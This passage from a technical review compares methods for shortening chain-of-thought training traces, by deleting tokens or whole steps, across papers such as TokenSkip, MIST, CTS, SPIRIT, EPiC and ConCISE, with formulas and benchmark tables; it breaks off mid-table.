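Every training example includes the ratio after the question, so a user can request a ratio at test time by writing it in the same place. About one in six traces has a ratio of 1 and stays complete, which is meant to preserve the model's ordinary reasoning ability.

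Xia and colleagues fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. With $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 16$, the trained part amounts to 0.2% of the parameters of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training that model took about two and a half hours on two consumer graphics cards.

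### Choosing the score

A simple importance score is self-information, which Selective Context, an earlier method for shortening prompts, had already used:

$$I_1(x_i) = -\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The lower the probability a language model gives a token, the higher the token scores. Deleting low-scoring tokens works badly for arithmetic. If a model gives "21" a probability of 0.99 after "26 − 5 =" and gives "Okay" a probability of 0.3 at the start of the trace, then "21" scores 0.01 and "Okay" scores 1.2, so the method deletes the result of the calculation and keeps the filler.

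Xia and colleagues reject self-information for two other reasons, both taken from the work on LLMLingua-2. Tokens near the end of a sentence tend to score low regardless of their importance, because the earlier words make them easy to predict. The score also doesn't account for anything after the token, including any later step that uses it.

LLMLingua-2, a small classifier, takes in the whole trace. Its developers had GPT-4 label tokens as important or unimportant, then trained the classifier to reproduce the labels. The score is the probability it assigns to the label "important":

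$$I_2(x_i) = P(\text{important} \mid x_i;\, x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

When Xia and colleagues tried both scores on GSM8K, LLMLingua-2 produced the better student model. Having GPT-4o choose which tokens to delete worked even better, but they judged it too expensive for large data sets. They acknowledged that LLMLingua-2 was not trained specifically on mathematics.

The formula they print for step 4 does not match their results. It sets the threshold at the γ-th percentile of the scores and keeps the tokens at or above it. With γ = 0.9, this would keep only the top tenth of the tokens. (The formula names a function from NumPy, a Python library, that expects percentiles from 0 to 100. Run literally, it would treat 0.9 as the 0.9th percentile and delete almost nothing.) Yet the trained model wrote 93% of the original length on GSM8K when the prompt asked for 0.9, and 53% when it asked for 0.5. The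 rule that fits these figures is

$$\tilde{c} = \{\,c_i : I(c_i) \ge Q_{1-\gamma}\,\}$$

where $Q_{1-\gamma}$ is the score that separates the lowest share $1-\gamma$ of the trace's tokens from the rest. In other words, TokenSkip keeps the top share γ, which is also how Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, describe it.

### Results on short traces

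The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Token ratios are again relative to the untuned model. Prompting means asking the untuned model to cut its reasoning by a given share, and truncation means stopping its output at a token limit.

| Method | Requested ratio | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K token ratio | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 86.2% | 1 | 48.6% | 1 |
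| Prompting | 0.9 | 84.1% | 1.06 | 48.6% | 0.93 |
| Prompting | 0.7 | 84.9% | 0.98 | 48.4% | 0.94 |
| Prompting | 0.5 | 83.7% | 0.89 | 47.8% | 0.94 |
| Truncation | 0.9 | 70.2% | 0.95 | 47.8% | 0.88 |
| Truncation | 0.7 | 25.9% | 0.70 | 45.0% | 0.77 |
| Truncation | 0.5 | 7.0% | 0.49 | 27.4% | 0.56 |
| TokenSkip | 1.0 | 86.7% | 1.00 | 48.2% | 1.00 |
| TokenSkip | 0.9 | 86.1% | 0.93 | 47.8% | 0.89 |
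| TokenSkip | 0.8 | 84.3% | 0.80 | 47.3% | 0.79 |
| TokenSkip | 0.7 | 82.5% | 0.70 | 46.7% | 0.69 |
| TokenSkip | 0.6 | 81.1% | 0.61 | 42.0% | 0.63 |
| TokenSkip | 0.5 | 78.2% | 0.53 | 40.2% | 0.58 |

On GSM8K, TokenSkip is clearly better than prompting, which barely shortens the traces, and truncation, which severely reduces accuracy because it cuts off the answer at the end. But TokenSkip's accuracy still falls steadily as the traces get shorter, and removing half the tokens lowers it by eight points.

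The MATH-500 results are less impressive. At a requested ratio of 0.9, truncation and TokenSkip have the same accuracy and almost the same length, probably because the untuned model's longest answers were mostly wrong already, so stopping them early barely reduced accuracy. TokenSkip does better than truncation at lower ratios. At about 290 tokens per trace, it scores 40.2% and truncation scores 27.4%.

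Different output limits make the MATH-500 figures harder to interpret. The untuned model could write up to 1,024 tokens. For TokenSkip, Xia and colleagues multiplied this limit by γ because many of its answers reached the limit, so at γ = 0.5 the model had to stop at 512 tokens. An answer that would have run to 1,000 tokens is then counted as 512 and usually marked wrong. The table therefore overstates how much the model learned to shorten its answers and understates its accuracy when it can finish.

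With the full limit restored, accuracy at ratios of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 rose to between 1.3 and 2.6 points above the untuned model's. The token ratios in the table do not apply to those runs. The model always picked its most probable next token, so raising the limit could only lengthen its answers. On GSM8K the limit stayed at 512 tokens for every ratio, so the token savings there come from training.

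Larger models lost less accuracy. On GSM8K, at a requested ratio of 0.6, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used 181 tokens instead of 313, and its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.7%. At the same setting, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 3.5 points and the 3-billion-parameter version lost 6.4. The benchmark being easy does not fully explain the largest model's small loss, because the 7-billion-parameter model already solved 91.4% of the problems before training.

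When Xia and colleagues added training traces cut to the lower ratios of 0.3 and 0.4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct no longer kept to the requested lengths at those ratios, and it followed the higher ratios less closely than before. They suspect that such heavy pruning removes information the model needs.

TokenSkip also leaves the number of steps unchanged. In one GSM8K example about the price of pastries, the trained model wrote 115 tokens instead of 180 but went through the same four steps, leaving out words such as "of" and "the". Keeping every step suits short traces, but with a long trace the student learns to imitate every failed attempt, like the detour through 10.5 in the example about Leo's age.

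### Scoring tokens from the model's own computation

MIST, a method from Zhao and colleagues, scores each token by how it affects the student's prediction of the correct answer, whereas LLMLingua-2 scores tokens without regard to whether the student uses them.

It relies on the residual stream, the vector of numbers that a language model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. Let $h_i$ stand for these vectors at token $i$ of a trace $c$, with question $x$ and correct answer $a$. The necessity of the token is the fall in the answer's log-probability when its vectors become zero:

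$$\phi_i = \log p(a \mid x, c) - \log p(a \mid x, c;\ h_i \to 0)$$

Its sufficiency is the gain when the model has no trace at all and receives only that token's vectors, inserted at the last position of the prompt:

$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid x;\ h_i\ \text{inserted}) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

Computing these exactly takes a separate run of the model for every token. MIST estimates them from gradients, which measure how fast the log-probability changes as a vector changes. At layer $l$, the estimate of necessity is

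$$\hat\phi_i^{(l)} = \left\langle \nabla_{h_i^{(l)}} \log p(a \mid x, c),\ h_i^{(l)} \right\rangle$$

The estimate of sufficiency has a similar form. Two backward passes give the gradients for all tokens and layers. MIST then takes a weighted sum over the layers, with more weight on those that push towards the answer, and combines necessity (weighted 0.6) with sufficiency (0.4).

The estimates agree fairly well with the exact scores. On GSM8K, 81% of the tokens in the estimated top half for necessity were also in the exact top half, compared with 76% for sufficiency and 50% expected by chance. The exact necessity and sufficiency rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.07 on 100 MATH traces. Using either score alone produced less accurate students than combining them.

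For the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues followed TokenSkip's training recipe and applied every scoring method to the same traces, which the student itself had written. Their baselines included perplexity, which here is the same as self-information, and attention rollout. Attention weights describe how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, and rollout combines them across layers into one score per token. The table shows averages over requested ratios from 0.5 to 0.9. The reference is the same model trained on complete traces.

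| Benchmark and model | MIST: accuracy change (token ratio) | TokenSkip | Perplexity | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4 (0.79) | −4.3 (0.80) | −29.2 (0.82) | −35.1 (0.79) |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −1.3 (0.87) | −2.1 (0.90) | −39.5 (0.74) | −28.8 (0.78) |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.3 (0.91) | −4.1 (0.90) | −14.1 (0.92) | −4.2 (1.00) |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 (0.89) | −2.3 (0.86) | −14.1 (0.89) | −2.6 (0.92) |

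Zhao and colleagues describe the accuracy changes as relative in one place and as percentage points in another, so the exact size of the changes is uncertain. Either way, MIST produced the most accurate student in all four settings. Its advantage over TokenSkip was small on GSM8K and larger on MATH-500, although with Llama-3.1-8B the MIST student's outputs were also slightly longer.

None of the methods shortened outputs as much as the training ratios imply. The five ratios average 0.7, but models trained on MIST's traces wrote 79% to 87% of the reference length on GSM8K and about 90% on MATH-500. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 0.5% more than the reference length with TokenSkip and 79% of it with MIST.

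MIST's score also has a weakness that better estimates would not fix. Tokens score highly if they help predict the answer once the trace is finished, so tokens that state the answer score very well. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a trace about spending $120, the tokens with high necessity include "$120". Keeping that token does little to help a student model that still has to work out the number.

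### How much better than random deletion?

A scoring method should do better than deleting tokens at random. Zhao and colleagues include random deletion as a control, along with a model trained on answers with no trace, but they show both in graphs rather than in their tables of averages. They name TokenSkip as the strongest baseline overall. If that holds in the four settings above, MIST leads random deletion by at least as much as it leads TokenSkip, which is 0.8 to 1.9 on GSM8K and 3.5 to 9.4 on MATH-500.

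The methods can be compared more directly by the kinds of token they keep. Random deletion at a ratio of 0.5 keeps half of every kind on average. On GSM8K traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B at that ratio, MIST kept 75% of the numbers and 66% of the mathematical operators. Perplexity kept 33% of the numbers and attention rollout kept 22%, both worse than chance. This probably explains much of their poor accuracy, since most of the harm from deletion comes from losing numbers and operators.

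The equation "26 − 5 = 21" has three numbers and two operators. If tokens survive independently, random deletion leaves the equation intact with probability $0.5^5$, or 3%. At the rates at which MIST keeps numbers and operators, the probability is $0.75^3 \times 0.66^2$, or 18%. Even deletion based on a good score would break most equations of this length at this ratio, unless the score tended to keep neighbouring tokens together.

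### Deleting one token at a time

The methods so far score each trace once and delete all the low-scoring tokens together. But a token's importance can change as others are deleted. If a trace states a result twice, either copy can be deleted, but not both. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, therefore delete one token at a time. At each step, they use a model to compute how probable the remaining text would be after each possible deletion, then make the one that leaves the highest probability. They repeat this until the trace reaches the chosen length.

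Their main version preserves the joint probability of the trace $R$ and the answer $A$, given the question $Q$. Deleting token $r_i$ changes the log-probability by

$$\log P(R_{-i}, A \mid Q) - \log P(R, A \mid Q) = I_1(r_i) - \Delta_i$$

where $R_{-i}$ is the trace without the token, $I_1(r_i)$ is the token's self-information given the question and the earlier text, and $\Delta_i$ is the total rise in self-information of everything after it. The procedure therefore deletes tokens that were hard to predict and that the later text does not depend on. This reverses the use of self-information in Selective Context, where a high value is a reason to keep a token. In the example about Leo's age, "21" is easy to predict after "26 − 5 =" and the later steps depend on it, so it should survive for both reasons.

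Singh and Hakkani-Tür had a language model sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K traces into six categories to see which kinds survived deletion. Numbers, operators and other symbols survived much more often than they would under random deletion. Pronouns and other references to earlier things were deleted first, and arithmetic words such as "twice" or "remaining" were also deleted early. Grammatical words, names and phrases that organise the reasoning were deleted at close to the average rate. TokenSkip favoured symbols less and removed grammatical words much faster.

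The students were Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which solved 25.0% and 31.5% of GSM8K before training. The teachers were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 91.0% and 82.3%. With traces of equal length, greedy deletion produced better students than TokenSkip, self-information, random deletion and an attention-based score on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and MATH. With random deletion and self-information, student performance dropped sharply when the traces were very short.

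Even so, training on each kind of pruned trace made the students more accurate than before. A weak student can evidently learn something from a strong teacher's damaged text, so improvement over the untrained student is poor evidence that the pruning was harmless.

The students also learned to write shorter traces. On GSM8K problems they averaged 189 tokens after training on complete traces, and 161, 148 and 134 after training on traces cut to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their length. The inference token ratios are 0.85, 0.78 and 0.71, close to the retained ratios. Most of the text remained readable, though small words and punctuation were missing.

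Preserving only the probability of the answer lowered the students' accuracy and made the deletions more like random ones. This supports the concern about MIST, whose scores also depend only on the answer. Accuracy fell further when the weaker Llama-2-7B chose the deletions, even though it still kept most of the symbols, so choosing what to delete apparently takes some skill at the task itself.

The method requires too much computation for long traces. Cutting a 250-token trace to 70% of its length takes about 16,000 probability computations. Singh and Hakkani-Tür needed about 20 hours on eight data-centre GPUs to prune 8,000 GSM8K traces this much, or 72 seconds of GPU time per trace. A 10,000-token trace would need 1,600 times as many computations, each on text 40 times as long. At the same speed, pruning it would take one GPU more than seven weeks.

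A small network may be a substitute that needs less compute. Using only the teacher's attention weights, it predicted the probabilities after each deletion with a correlation of 0.88 on 1,000 GSM8K traces it had not trained on. Attention rollout, which uses a fixed formula, did badly in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the useful information is probably in particular parts of the attention pattern that such a formula doesn't separate.

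### TokenSkip on long traces

Xia and colleagues expected TokenSkip to have more potential on long traces but did not test it on them. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* and got poor results. They pruned DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces in several ways and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version.

Their own method, Conditional Token Selection (CTS), changes the score. It compares how surprising each token is with and without knowledge of the question and the correct answer:

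$$r_i = \mathrm{PPL}(y_i \mid y_{<i}) - \mathrm{PPL}(y_i \mid x, a, y_{<i})$$

Here PPL is perplexity, the inverse of the token's probability. A token scores high if it is much easier to predict when the question and answer are known. A separate model computes the scores. It was first trained on traces that DeepSeek-R1 had cut down to their essential tokens. Without this training, the model tended to delete common symbols that later equations needed, such as the 3 in 1/3.

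The next table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. The retained ratios are the ones the pruning actually reached.

| Training traces | Retained ratio | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 90.2% (5,012) | 40.0% (23,041) | 51.5% (12,000) |
| TokenSkip | 0.88 | 86.6% (4,941) | 40.0% (19,985) | 50.0% (12,455) |
| TokenSkip | 0.80 | 83.4% (5,549) | 26.7% (20,945) | 50.0% (13,275) |
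| TokenSkip | 0.71 | 78.2% (6,566) | 16.7% (24,718) | 43.4% (15,531) |
| TokenSkip | 0.62 | 62.8% (8,595) | 10.0% (27,748) | 38.8% (16,764) |
| TokenSkip | 0.50 | 47.8% (9,824) | 3.3% (26,555) | 31.8% (19,121) |
| CTS | 0.87 | 91.6% (4,703) | 50.0% (21,668) | 60.6% (10,413) |
| CTS | 0.81 | 90.8% (4,922) | 43.4% (21,767) | 53.5% (13,136) |
| CTS | 0.74 | 86.4% (3,310) | 33.3% (10,448) | 57.1% (10,372) |
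| CTS | 0.66 | 81.0% (3,787) | 16.7% (10,308) | 48.0% (9,712) |
| CTS | 0.58 | 75.6% (2,036) | 10.0% (3,196) | 46.5% (2,906) |

Using TokenSkip to halve the length of the training traces nearly doubled the length of the student's output on MATH-500 and almost halved its accuracy. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, the same base model had lost only 0.4 points on GSM8K at a requested ratio of 0.6. Their results for short traces did not carry over, though they had used the model's own short traces and an easier benchmark.

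Yuan and colleagues found that the students often got stuck on hard questions, repeating phrases until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. They suspect TokenSkip had deleted tokens that mark the end of the reasoning, and they note that the LLMLingua-2 classifier was trained on MeetingBank, a collection of meeting records. Some of TokenSkip's answers in the original MATH-500 tests may have run into the output limit for the same reason. If that limit shrinks with γ, it would cut repetitive answers off earlier, and the lower token counts would look like savings.

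The 4,096-token limit on training examples complicates the comparison somewhat. The similar DeepSeek-R1 traces used to train the scoring model averaged about 5,800 tokens, so many raw traces must have been cut off or excluded. But the limit cannot explain why outputs grew longer with heavier TokenSkip pruning, because heavier pruning lets more traces fit in full.

Token deletion does not always cause looping. Another baseline, the original LLMLingua, scores tokens with a small language model. At a retained ratio of 0.55, its student wrote only 1,998 tokens on MATH-500, but its accuracy was just 53.6%. CTS also avoided looping, and it was more accurate than TokenSkip even when it kept slightly less text, scoring 75.6% at a ratio of 0.58 against TokenSkip's 62.8% at 0.62.

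Mild pruning with CTS seems harmless. The gain on AIME at a ratio of 0.87 is three problems out of 30, which could easily be chance. At 0.58, the student solved three AIME problems instead of twelve but kept more than four-fifths of its accuracy on MATH-500. Better token scores make pruning usable on long traces, but only for modest cuts when the problems are hard.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pruning the Unsurprising* that code is even less suitable for token deletion. Deleting one variable name can make a whole block of code meaningless, whereas a reader can usually restore a missing "the". Their method instead deletes complete steps and leaves the wording within each step unchanged. They used TokenSkip as a baseline for training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to programming-contest problems.

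## Deleting whole steps

The sentences left after step pruning still read normally, unlike those in a token-pruned trace, but one may rely on a deleted result. Some developers treat each sentence as a step, some split traces at the blank lines between paragraphs, and some have a language model mark the boundaries.

### Text after the first correct answer

The most obvious steps to delete are those that follow the first correct answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, studied this habit, known as overthinking, in models of 2024. A simple way to measure it is the average share of a trace that the model writes before it has the right answer:

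$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma_i\,\frac{F_i}{T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of trace $i$, $F_i$ is the number of tokens up to and including the first correct answer, and $\sigma_i$ is 1 if the trace gets the problem right and 0 if it doesn't. In the trace about Leo's age, the first correct answer ends at token 94 of 122, so the efficiency is 0.77. The failed attempt that led to 10.5 counts as useful because it comes before the answer. The measure therefore doesn't count any waste in the search for the first correct answer.

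More recently, *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure redundancy step by step. Three reasoning models labelled each step that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote on MATH-500 as valid, faulty, redundant or an invalid reflection, meaning a check that doesn't improve anything. A majority vote decided each label, and people reviewed cases with strong disagreement. The paper is from August 2026, but the work dates from May 2025 and the tested models are early DeepSeek-R1 distillations.

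The judges counted 102 faulty steps, 124 invalid reflections and 132 redundant steps, but Pan and colleagues do not give the total these counts come from. The counts are unlikely to be averages per trace, because they add up to 358 and the average trace had 146 steps. If they are totals for all 500 problems, fewer than 1% of the steps had any fault, which would be surprisingly few for a model known for overthinking.

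The counts are more useful for comparing models. After fine-tuning on the shortest correct samples, the average number of steps fell by 47%, but the number of redundant steps fell by only 26%. If both figures cover the same answers, redundant steps made up a larger share of the shorter traces than of the original ones. Selecting for length evidently removed a lot of useful text too.

### Cutting after the first correct solution

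A developer can cut each training trace right after the first correct answer, or keep one check after it. For the trace about Leo's age, the first option leaves 94 tokens. The second also keeps the sentence that starts "Let me double-check", which brings the total to 112 tokens and the retained ratio to 0.92.

Qiao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, tested the version with one check as a baseline, following Chen, Xu and colleagues. They sampled eight traces per question, took the shortest correct one, and deleted everything after the first check that followed the answer. The answer is hard to locate because a model may reach it several times in different forms. They used a large language model, Qwen-Max, to find it and to group the checking steps. Qwen-Max became less reliable on traces longer than 5,000 tokens, so they annotated all traces over 3,000 tokens by hand.

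After training on this data, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's outputs were about a third shorter on GSM8K and MATH-500, with no clear change in accuracy. But the recipe both selects short traces and cuts them, so the result does not show how much each method contributed.

Selecting short samples may by itself explain much of the reduction in length. When Pan and colleagues trained the same model on the shortest of 16 samples without cutting them, its output on MATH-500 fell to 59% of the original length and its accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. Deng and colleagues had found that this kind of selection produced no saving with the same model, averaged over five benchmarks. Pan and colleagues updated all the model's parameters on about 10,000 problems and limited samples to 8,192 tokens. Details like these seem to make a large difference to how much selection shortens the output.

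### Scoring steps by perplexity

Steps before the answer may also be unnecessary, and finding them requires some kind of score. Cui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the perplexity of the whole trace. Their method, SPIRIT, computes

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x, r) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i})\right)$$

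where $x$ is the question and $r$ is a trace of $N$ tokens. A low value means that the model finds the trace easy to predict. SPIRIT then repeats the following procedure:

1. Try deleting each step in turn and find the deletion that gives the lowest perplexity.
2. If that perplexity is above an upper threshold, stop and keep the step.
3. If it is below a lower threshold, delete the step.
4. If it is between the two, have a language model merge the step into its neighbours. Keep the merged version if its perplexity is lower than that of the trace with the step deleted, and otherwise delete the step.

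Both thresholds are multiples of the original trace's perplexity. The merging in step 4 is meant to repair gaps left by deletion. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, 4 students in a class of 40 are absent, and three quarters of the rest are in the classroom. Deleting the sentence that computes 40 − 4 = 36 leaves the 36 in the next calculation unexplained. Merging the two steps gives (40 − 4) × 3/4 = 27.

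The evidence for using perplexity comes mainly from prompting experiments. Cui and colleagues deleted random steps from worked examples in a prompt and measured how well a model then solved new problems of the same type. Across three mathematical tasks and two models, accuracy was lower when perplexity was higher, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.997. These were narrow tasks, such as solving linear equations, in which every example had the same steps.

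Perplexity has a drawback as a score because it is an average per token. Let $I$ be the total self-information of the trace. Suppose a step has $n_s$ tokens and self-information $I_s$, and deleting it raises the self-information of the later text by $\Delta_s$. Then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{-s} = \frac{I - I_s + \Delta_s}{N - n_s}$$

For example, a trace with $N = 100$ and $I = 50$ has a log-perplexity of 0.5. One 20-token step contains an unexpected idea that later steps use, so $I_s = 20$ and $\Delta_s = 5$. Deleting it lowers the log-perplexity to 35/80, or 0.44. Another 20-token step is routine and nothing depends on it, so $I_s = 4$ and $\Delta_s = 0$. Deleting it raises the log-perplexity to 46/80, or 0.58. SPIRIT would delete the step with the unexpected idea first because that results in the lower log-perplexity.

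Step entropy is cheaper to compute, because it needs no trial deletions. It adds up the model's uncertainty at each token of a step $s$:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{i \in s}\;\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, r_{<i})\,\log p(v \mid x, r_{<i})$$

where $v$ runs over every possible next token. A pruning rule based on this score deletes the steps with the lowest entropy, on the grounds that the model could easily have predicted them. That is nearly the reverse of SPIRIT's preference for deleting surprising steps. It also shares the weakness of self-information as a token score, since the result of a calculation can be easy to predict and still essential. Because the score is a sum, short steps also tend to get low scores simply for being short.

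### Separating derivations from checks

A developer can first sort the steps by what they do, instead of giving every step the same kind of score. *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a graph. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large commercial model, divides each trace into reasoning steps and connecting phrases such as "let me check that", then draws an arrow from one step to another if the second relies on the first.

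Only a step with exactly one arrow in and one arrow out can be deleted. Its score compares the perplexity of the text from that step to the next one in the graph, with and without the step:

$$\text{score}(s) = \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{without } s} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{with } s}$$

The untrained student computes the perplexities, and the procedure deletes the lowest-scoring steps without repairing the gaps. Zhao and colleagues applied it to derivation steps, verification steps, and both. They also tried deleting every step of the chosen kind, regardless of score.

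Zhao and colleagues trained two distilled reasoning models, the students, on about 17,000 traces. The table shows the results of deleting every step of a given kind. The token ratio compares each student's total token count across five benchmarks to that of the same model trained on complete traces.

| Student | Deleted steps | GSM8K accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
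| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 88.6% | 82.8% | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Verification | 89.0% | 86.0% | 0.90 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Derivation | 81.4% | 48.8% | 0.18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Both | 36.1% | 14.8% | 0.11 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 80.4% | 81.2% | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Verification | 82.5% | 84.2% | 0.94 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Derivation | 73.2% | 51.4% | 0.37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Both | 13.4% | 14.4% | 0.10 |

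Deleting verification steps was clearly less harmful than deleting derivations, but it shortened the students' outputs by only 6% to 10%, although the one pruned training trace that Zhao and colleagues print lost 64% of its tokens. The students were already reasoning models that checked their work, and this light fine-tuning may not have changed that habit much.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that pruning checks improves reasoning, because average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose by five to six points. Roughly half of that gain comes from AMC23, a competition set so small that each problem is worth 2.5 points. The Llama student scored 65% on it after training on complete traces, between 37.5% and 60% when some verification steps were deleted from the traces, and 80% when all of them were. This erratic pattern is probably mostly due to chance. The gains of about three points on MATH-500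 are more believable, but they amount to only 15 or 16 problems.

In another comparison, Zhao and colleagues kept the checks and deleted only the connecting phrases around them. Average accuracy fell to about 31%. A drop that large suggests the phrases were important, although the researchers take it to mean that the phrases matter little and the steps matter more. Oddly, the Llama student still solved 81% of MATH-500 but only 32% of the easier GSM8K. A change in answer format could produce this pattern, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning.

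The printed example also shows that a check can be hard to tell from a derivation. The problem is to find the ratio of a room's length to its perimeter. The room is 19 feet by 11, so the ratio is 19:60. The original trace then includes a step to see whether the ratio can be simplified, which the pruned trace omits. The step changes nothing here because 19 and 60 have no common factor, but for a room 20 feet by 10 it would reduce 20:60 to 1:3. A student that learns to skip this step could leave such an answer unsimplified.

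### Keeping the beginning and the end

Jia, Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *EPiC*, use no score at all. Their method divides a trace into $n$ paragraphs and keeps the paragraphs numbered

$$\left\{1, \dots, \left\lfloor \tfrac{\tau n}{2} \right\rfloor\right\} \cup \left\{n - \left\lfloor \tfrac{\tau n}{2} \right\rfloor + 1, \dots, n\right\}$$

where $\tau$ is the share to keep. With $\tau = 0.5$ and 40 paragraphs, it keeps the first 10 and the last 10. Jia and colleagues expect the beginning to interpret the problem, the end to settle on a solution, and the middle to contain exploration that the student can do without. They do not repair the gap in the middle.

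Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which normally writes short traces, on 93,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. The next table gives its results on MATH-500. They did not test it on GSM8K.

| Training traces | Accuracy | Average tokens | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 82.6% | 697 | – |
| Complete | 90.2% | 3,214 | 51.9 hours |
| First and last quarters | 90.2% | 3,109 | 34.0 hours |
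| First half | 89.6% | 3,178 | 34.2 hours |
| Last half | 84.6% | 3,089 | 32.0 hours |
| TokenSkip at 0.5 | 81.0% | 4,862 | 30.0 hours |

EPiC reduced the training time by about a third without lowering accuracy. It made almost no difference to inference costs, because its student wrote 97% as much as the student of complete traces. Jia and colleagues consider this a success, since they wanted cheaper training and regard long outputs as a sign that the student has learned to reason. A developer who wants shorter answers would regard it as a failure. (The TokenSkip row agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that heavy token pruning of long traces makes students write more.)

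The outputs probably stayed long because the cut affects only one place in each trace. Everywhere else, the student trains on DeepSeek-R1's usual paragraphs in their usual order, so it learns to write paragraphs like them, and a half-finished solution contains no cue for when to jump to the end. Words like "wait" and "hmm" also appeared about as often as before, at 17.5 per answer compared with 17.6.

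In another experiment, Jia and colleagues tested the middle of the traces more directly by replacing the text in the middle half with random sentences from Wikipedia, leaving only words like "wait" in place. The student still solved 89.4% of MATH-500, so it clearly did not need the content of those paragraphs to learn how to solve such problems. But this only shows redundancy in the training data. The trained student still writes a middle section when it solves a new problem, and the experiment does not show that it could leave that section out.

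The result did not hold for every student. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 78.2% after training on complete traces and 75.0% after training on traces shortened with EPiC. Both versions averaged exactly 9,000 tokens, the maximum allowed, so every answer must have reached the limit and comparing their lengths is uninformative.

### Joining parts of different traces

Pan and colleagues avoid some gaps by borrowing a continuation from another trace. ChainPrune samples 16 traces per problem and looks for steps with nearly the same meaning. If one trace reaches such a step quickly and another finishes quickly from there, the method can join the start of the first to the end of the second and drop the steps in between. The step after the join still follows because the statement before it is equivalent to the one it originally followed.

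To find matching steps, ChainPrune turns each step $u$ into a vector $e_u$ and measures the similarity

$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{e_u \cdot e_v}{\lVert e_u\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}$$

Two similarly worded steps may differ in an important number, so the method also substitutes one for the other and accepts the match only if the model's uncertainty about the trace rises by no more than a small tolerance. It then looks among the correct joined traces for one that is shortest in both tokens and steps. The correct sample with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps in only 34% of Pan and colleagues' training problems.

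ChainPrune raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.4% to 93.0% and cut its output from 4,621 tokens to 2,643. Redundant steps fell by 66%, compared with 51% for all steps. Part of the benefit comes from the training method, which combines the ordinary fine-tuning loss with direct preference optimization, so the figures do not show what joined traces would achieve in plain supervised fine-tuning.

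### Preventing checks while the trace is being written

Qiao and colleagues change the trace while the model is writing it. They argue that reasoning models often check correct steps because their confidence in those steps is too low. Their method, ConCISE, builds a training trace in two ways.

The first, confidence injection, applies throughout the trace. If the model's next step contains a word such as "wait", "alternatively" or "verify", the program discards that step, adds a short phrase such as "This part checks out" to the context, and has the model write the step again. The program accepts the second version even if it is another check.

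The second, early stopping, applies once the model has given an answer. After each step, the program adds the words "So, I'm" and reads off how likely the model is to continue with an expression of confidence:

$$\hat{c} = p(\text{confident}) + p(\text{sure}) + p(\text{pretty})\left[\,p(\text{confident} \mid \text{pretty}) + p(\text{sure} \mid \text{pretty})\,\right]$$

The trace ends if $\hat{c}$ is above 0.5. On average, $\hat{c}$ was low right after the first answer, rose sharply after one check, and reached 0.93 by the last check.

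Deleting steps leaves gaps because the model wrote the later steps with the deleted text in context. ConCISE discards a check before the model writes the steps that follow, so they cannot refer to it. Qiao and colleagues therefore expect the traces to be more coherent. A small mismatch may remain because the model writes the new step after a phrase that the published algorithm leaves out of the trace.

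Qiao and colleagues used the same 2,000 MATH training questions to compare ConCISE with two deletion methods: the cut after one check and a version of SPIRIT that removed 30% of the steps. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, with the token ratio relative to the untuned model in brackets.

| Training traces | 7B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, GSM8K | 1.5B model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
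| None (untuned model) | 93.1% (1) | 90.8% (1) | 85.4% (1) | 82.2% (1) |
| Shortest of 8, cut after one check | 93.0% (0.69) | 92.2% (0.66) | 85.2% (0.54) | 84.0% (0.69) |
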